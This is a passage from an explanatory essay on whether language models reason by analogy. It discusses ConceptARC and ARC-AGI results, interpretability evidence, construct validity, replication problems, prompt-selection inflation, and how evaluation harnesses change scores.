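| Qwen3-32B | 10.5 | 24.8 | 9.2 | 5.2 | 1.1 | 4.3 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus | 7.1 | 19.2 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
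| Qwen3-8B | 4.0 | 5.8 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |

The models did best when the rule depended on where objects were, and worst when they had to compare or count them. They averaged 31 per cent, compared with 54 per cent on the original ConceptARC. Contamination could explain part of that gap, but some of the new tasks may be harder. For instance, counts now appear as coloured stripes laid over the grid.

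Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one test input in 93.2 per cent of tasks but all ten in only 23.2 per cent. In the other 70 per cent, it succeeded on some inputs and failed on others that followed the same rule. Faulty tasks are unlikely to be the main reason, since in 68.9 per cent of tasks every input was solved by at least one model. The model may have found a rule that works only for some grids, or it may have found the right rule but made slips, since a single wrong cell counts as a failure. A solver that always knew the rule but had a 10 per cent chance of getting each grid wrong would solve all ten in only 35 per cent of tasks.

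Mondorf and colleagues recorded the models' activations at the end of the third solved example, before the models had written anything. They measured how often two tasks with the same label had more similar activations than two tasks with different labels, where chance is 50 per cent. In the early layers of Qwen3.5-27B, tasks grouped mainly by layout. By layer 39, they grouped most strongly by action (73.4 per cent), followed by concept (64.5), layout (62.5) and how objects were selected (57.7). Two recolouring tasks therefore tended to have more similar activations than two tasks about "inside and outside".

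The grouping by action weakened only slightly, to 71.6 per cent, when the researchers compared only tasks with visually similar grids. The model's activations evidently contain information about the operation that simple visual features don't capture. But the measurement is correlational, as the researchers acknowledge, because they did not change these activations to see whether the answers changed. It also leaves out the long written reasoning that follows, where a reasoning model may do most of its problem-solving.

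The researchers also trained a much smaller network, VARC, on the solved examples. It solved 17.6 per cent of test inputs with three examples per task and 77.4 per cent with 24. Its representations grouped by action even more strongly, at 86.2 per cent. VARC learned every task directly, so this kind of grouping is not evidence of zero-shot reasoning.

### By analogy, or as people do

If reasoning by analogy means representing a relation and applying it to new items, the patching and ablation results show that Llama 3 70B does this for ABA and ABB patterns. The evidence for verbal relations is more mixed, because the representations that cause the answers also depend on format. For stories and grids, researchers have found suggestive structure inside the models but have not shown that the models use it. None of these results establishes the very general capacity claimed for GPT-3 in the 2023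 paper.

The evidence that models reason as people do is much weaker. Psychologists' theories of analogy describe the steps but not how the brain carries them out. Many mechanisms would fit these theories, as the variety among Li and Webb's small networks suggests. Psychologists have used ABA and ABB patterns to study rule learning in seven-month-old infants, but using the same test on models doesn't show that they share the infants' mechanism. Yang and colleagues note that the content of a problem affects people's reasoning as well as the model's. This is a real resemblance, but many imperfect reasoners would share it. A nonhuman mechanism could still be competent, so doubts about human likeness don't weaken the evidence that models reason by analogy.

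It is also uncertain how far the findings apply to the largest closed models. According to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), most detailed analyses have used small models, narrow tasks or artificial tests. Results from small models can mislead, as with the proverb stories, where the Llama models did poorly and two closed models did well. A mechanism found in Llama 3 also can't simply be attributed to GPT-3, because a network's mechanisms depend on its training data, and outsiders don't know what GPT-3 was trained on.

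An experiment on letter strings could bear more directly on the original dispute. Researchers would need an open model that can solve puzzles with a shuffled alphabet. They could record the model's activations for "next" in the ordinary alphabet and insert them while it works on a shuffled puzzle that calls for the previous letter. If the model then gave the next letter in the shuffled order, it would have a representation of "next" that guides its answers and doesn't depend on the alphabet.

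## From test scores to a general ability

A representation of "next" that worked in any alphabet would explain a model's success on only one kind of puzzle. Webb and colleagues made the broader claim that GPT-3 has a very general capacity to find and apply relations. Their evidence was its scores on four tasks, so the claim depends on whether those scores measure something general.

### Construct validity

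Psychologists call an ability such as analogical reasoning a construct. Researchers cannot measure it directly, as they can measure height, so they estimate it from test scores. A test has construct validity if it measures the construct its designers intended.

Psychologists developed the idea for personality and intelligence tests. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) applied it to language models. Twenty-nine reviewers examined 445 benchmarks and found that only 16 per cent used statistical methods to compare results. The table lists the main kinds of validity and the GPT-3 study's evidence for each.

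| Kind of validity | Question | GPT-3 study |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Does the test look like a test of analogy? | Yes, for all four tasks |
| Content | Do the problems cover every important part of the ability? | Partly, since the solver seldom has to think of a helpful earlier situation unaided |
| Convergent | Do scores agree with other tests of analogy? | Mixed, with GPT-3 ahead of students on matrices and behind on stories |
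| Discriminant | Do scores differ from those on tests of other abilities? | No comparison |
| Criterion | Do scores predict success outside the test? | A few problems, such as the gumballs |

The argument for a general ability relies mostly on correlations between different kinds of tests. People who do well on verbal analogies tend to do well on visual and mathematical ones too. Webb and colleagues cite this correlation and take GPT-3's success on the Digit Matrices as evidence that the model has acquired the core capabilities behind analogy.

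But the correlation describes differences between people. It may exist because some people have a better working memory or concentrate harder, which helps on every such test. A language model's scores needn't have a similar common cause. The version of GPT-3 that did well on matrices and letter strings scored near chance on verbal analogies, a combination that would be very unusual in a student.

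Researchers could find out whether the tests go together in models by giving them to many models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the latent factor model as the simplest way to analyse such data. In its basic form, with one ability, it is:

```
score of model i on test j = loading of test j × ability of model i + remainder
```

The loading measures how strongly the test depends on the ability. If the scores are standardised and the remainders are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Two analogy tests with loadings of 0.8 should correlate at 0.64, while a test of something else, with a loading of 0.1, should correlate with each at 0.08.

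Size is a likely confound here. Larger models with more training data do better on almost everything, so scores on analogies and spelling might correlate across models even if the two skills had nothing in common. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary correlate among schoolchildren because both increase with age. Researchers would have to compare models of about the same size, or account for size in the analysis, before calling the common factor "reasoning".

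Criterion validity can fail when models with the same overall benchmark score perform differently on real work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark scores, but on the work tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. No model met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

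### Whether the Digit Matrices are equivalent to Raven's

Raven's Progressive Matrices have long been used to measure fluid intelligence in people. The Digit Matrices were new in 2022 and had no such record, so the case for treating them as an intelligence test depends on how closely they resemble Raven's. Hodel and West report that Melanie Mitchell denied in 2023 that the two are "essentially equivalent in complexity and difficulty".

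Someone solving a Raven's problem has to pick out the shapes in a picture and separate their attributes, such as size and shading, before looking for a rule. The Digit Matrices don't require this step, because brackets mark the cells and each attribute is already a separate digit. Webb and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that GPT-3 received "pseudo-symbolic inputs".

To address the question of difficulty, they compare their 40 students' error rates with earlier data from 80 people on Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices. Error rates were very similar overall and for problems with one rule, two rules or a logical rule. Raven's has no three-rule problems to compare. They conclude that the two tests probably draw on similar core reasoning processes.

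This is good evidence that the two tests don't differ greatly in difficulty for people. It is much weaker evidence that they measure the same thing, because people might find a crossword and a chess puzzle equally hard. Giving both tests to the same people would be more informative. If those who did well on one also did well on the other, there would be more reason to apply the existing evidence about what Raven's measures to the Digit Matrices.

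Even that would not answer Mitchell's objection for models. Most people pick out shapes without effort, so removing this step hardly changes the test for them, but it can make a large difference to a model. For example, o3 solved about three-quarters of the ConceptARC puzzles as text but fewer than a third as images. GPT-3 could not process images, so its score is evidence about finding rules in symbols that someone else has already separated, which is only part of what Raven's requires.

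### Repeating the study with another model

In a 2025 replication released by the Institute for Replication, De Varda and colleagues gave Mixtral-8x7B the original matrices and letter strings. They used a larger set of stories because the original set was too small to detect the effects reliably.

On the matrices and the stories, the results went in the same direction as before and were again statistically significant. For the stories, this means that Mixtral did worse than people, as GPT-3 had. On the letter strings, Mixtral did not surpass people, whereas GPT-3 had.

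De Varda and colleagues call their study a direct replication. In psychology, that usually means repeating an experiment with new people from the same population. But the original study tested a single model, GPT-3, which was no longer available, so theirs tests whether the result extends to another model, Mixtral. The letter-string result could differ because GPT-3's lead over humans was fragile, as Lewis and Mitchell's higher human scores also suggest, or because Mixtral was worse at these puzzles. Without access to GPT-3, nobody can tell these explanations apart.

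Once a company withdraws a model, researchers also can't run follow-up experiments on it. They can reanalyse GPT-3's saved answers, but they can't print numbers beside a shuffled alphabet to see whether the model's score recovers, or move the blank in a matrix. Researchers who study a closed model should therefore save every output, with token probabilities where the company provides them, and repeat the main test on an open model while both are available.

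### Prompts, versions and unreported attempts

Researchers testing a model must choose a version and a prompt. Webb and colleagues reported results for several of each, so readers can see that the older versions of GPT-3 did well on only some tasks. Omitting those versions from the supplement would have made the ability look more widespread than it was.

Unreported attempts inflate a score even if no prompt is really better than another. Suppose that a model's true accuracy is 60 per cent with every prompt, and that a researcher tries several prompts on 100 problems each and reports the best result. If chance affects each result independently, the average reported score is:

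| Prompts tried | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 per cent |
| 5 | 65.7 per cent |
| 10 | 67.5 per cent |
| 20 | 69.1 per cent |

If the researcher uses the same 100 problems each time, the results will be correlated, so the inflation will be smaller. In either case, the researcher can avoid the inflation by choosing the prompt on one set of problems and reporting the score on another. Conversely, a critic who tries ten prompts and publishes the worst result will make the model look less capable than it is.

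Registering a study in advance would prevent much of this. Before the test, the researchers would publish the model version, the prompts, the scoring rule, the number of runs, the most important comparison and the result that would count against their claim. Webb's prediction about the altered letter strings was an informal version of this. He made it before Hodel and West tested any students, so the students' scores could prove him wrong.

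But registration is easier to evade with models than with people. Recruiting 100 students costs money and leaves records, while a researcher can run a study on a model in an afternoon, look at the result, and then register the study. Registration also doesn't prevent contamination or correct a test that measures the wrong thing. A stronger safeguard is for an independent organisation to keep the test problems secret and run the models itself.

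### The ARC-AGI tests

ARC Prize, a foundation, runs the best-known tests of reasoning on unfamiliar problems. Its first test, ARC-AGI-1, uses the coloured-grid puzzles of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Developers may train on a public set of puzzles, but the scores that count come from hidden sets. According to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried one of the hidden sets scored 97 and 98 per cent.

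In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, now known as o3-preview, scored 75.7 per cent on ARC-AGI within ARC Prize's limit on computing costs, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing. The foundation's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* describes an ability to adapt to new tasks that no earlier GPT model had shown. OpenAI had trained the model on the public puzzles, so the result was not zero-shot in the sense of "without direct training". OpenAI released a different version of o3 the following April, so outsiders could never test the model that set the record.

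o3's success predicted little about the next test, ARC-AGI-2, which also uses grids but has harder rules. Chollet expected o3 to do badly on it. According to Maginative's *OpenAI's o3 Sets New Record, Scoring 87.5% on ARC-AGI Benchmark*, early data suggested o3 would score below 30 per cent, while a clever person would still score over 95. When the test came out in March 2025, reasoning models scored in single digits.

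A year later the same thing happened with ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the grids with small turn-based games. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the player gets no instructions, rules or stated goal. The Decoder reported that people solved all 135 games, but the best model scored 0.37 per cent. The score depends partly on how many actions a model needs compared with people, so the model may have made progress in more games than 0.37 per cent suggests.

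Both tests have since become much less of an obstacle:

| Test | Date | System | Score, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with added software for revising answers | 54 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2026 | Fields Model, a competition entry by Yi-Chia Chen | 91.25 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37 |
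| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 |

The 2025 scores come from ARC Prize (2025), and the December 2026 scores come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). The ARC-AGI-2 rows are not strictly comparable, because Chen built his system for the competition, while Claude Opus 4.5 is a general-purpose model.

High scores on one test were thus weak evidence that the same model would do well on the next, but better evidence that later models would. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 about five months after the test's release.

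### One model with two scores

The scores for ARC-AGI-3 in the table come from the foundation's standard harness. A harness is the software around a model that determines which tools it has and what it can remember between requests. The standard one lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. ARC Prize also ran Astra with a "provider adapter", which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both sets of results, in per cent:

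| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |

Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter even when reasoning effort was set to none. She also points out that many reports, including one by her own outlet, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent using the adapter to the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent on the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard harness, which is still a very large improvement.

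Her headline goes too far, though, because the adapter removes an obstacle without giving the model any information about the games. A person who plays an unfamiliar game remembers what she was thinking a move ago, while a model on the standard harness keeps only what it wrote down. The lower score therefore probably understates Astra's ability to work out the rules of a new game. The standard harness is still useful for comparing companies' models under equal conditions. In December, Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher on it than GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 70.3 per cent there and 100 per cent with an adapter.

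The harness also complicates an analysis of why models failed in the spring. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the foundation studied 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In one game, Opus noticed that one action rotated a container and another poured paint, but never realised that it should line up the container before pouring. GPT-5.5 mistook another game for the arcade game Breakout. Opus also solved the first level of a game while wrongly believing that clicking teleported its character, then failed the second because it kept that belief. Solving a level doesn't prove that the model understood the rule, just as solving some grids of a ConceptARC-100 task did not mean solving them all.

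The analysis attributes such failures to the models' reasoning. But in July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of the paint game once the software kept its earlier reasoning. No leading model had got past the first level on the official harness. Lost reasoning may therefore have caused failures that looked like a lack of understanding, though Sol was a newer model than Opus 4.7, so the result doesn't prove that Opus would have succeeded too.

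### Narrow successes or tests chosen for failure

One reading of this record is that each success was narrow. Developers trained models on a format until they mastered it, and a new format exposed the same weakness. Very small networks provide some of the best evidence for this. ARC Prize reports that one with 7 million parameters, a 25,000th as many as GPT-3, scored 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 but only 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Such a network can do nothing except puzzles of this kind, so a model can score 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 without a general ability.

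The foundation also believes that practice on the public puzzles raised large models' scores on its first two tests, because the hidden puzzles were too similar. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained only grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC or colours, but the model referred to the numbers by the colours that ARC assigns to them. Its training data must have included many such puzzles, although we can't tell from this how much they improved its scores.

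The other reading is that the first scores were low because the foundation had looked for tasks that models failed. It says it designs each test to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". Choosing tasks this way can make a small gap look large. Suppose there are 100 kinds of puzzle, of which people can solve 95 and a model 90, and that the model's failures are unrelated to people's. People will be able to solve about 9 or 10 kinds that the model can't. On a test made only of those, people would score 100 per cent and the model zero, although they were nearly equal overall.

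The selection also affects the human results. ARC-AGI-2 contains only puzzles that at least two people solved, out of the two to ten who tried each one, so it could include a puzzle that eight out of ten people failed. So people can solve every puzzle, but a typical person wouldn't necessarily get full marks.

Both readings lead us to expect low first scores, so those scores don't favour either one. The narrow reading fits o3-preview well, since that model had trained on the format and its successors did badly on harder grids. It fits the later results on ARC-AGI-3 less well. Astra, a general-purpose model, was given no instructions and needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. Memorised solutions can't easily explain that, though a developer could have trained a model on the public games or on thousands of imitations. Selection explains why the gap looked so wide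 in March, but the gap was still real. If designers can keep finding tasks that are easy for people and hard for a model, the model's ability is less general than people's in at least that respect.

A better test would not select tasks for difficulty. Researchers could define a broad range of puzzles and games, draw a random sample before any person or model has tried them, and keep every sampled task whatever the results. They would give the sample to models whose training had already ended, using a harness registered in advance. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 and could include such a sample alongside the tasks it has selected for difficulty. If today's models did well on the random tasks and badly on the selected ones, selection would account for most of the low first scores. If they did badly on both while people did well, the models' successes so far would look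 narrow.
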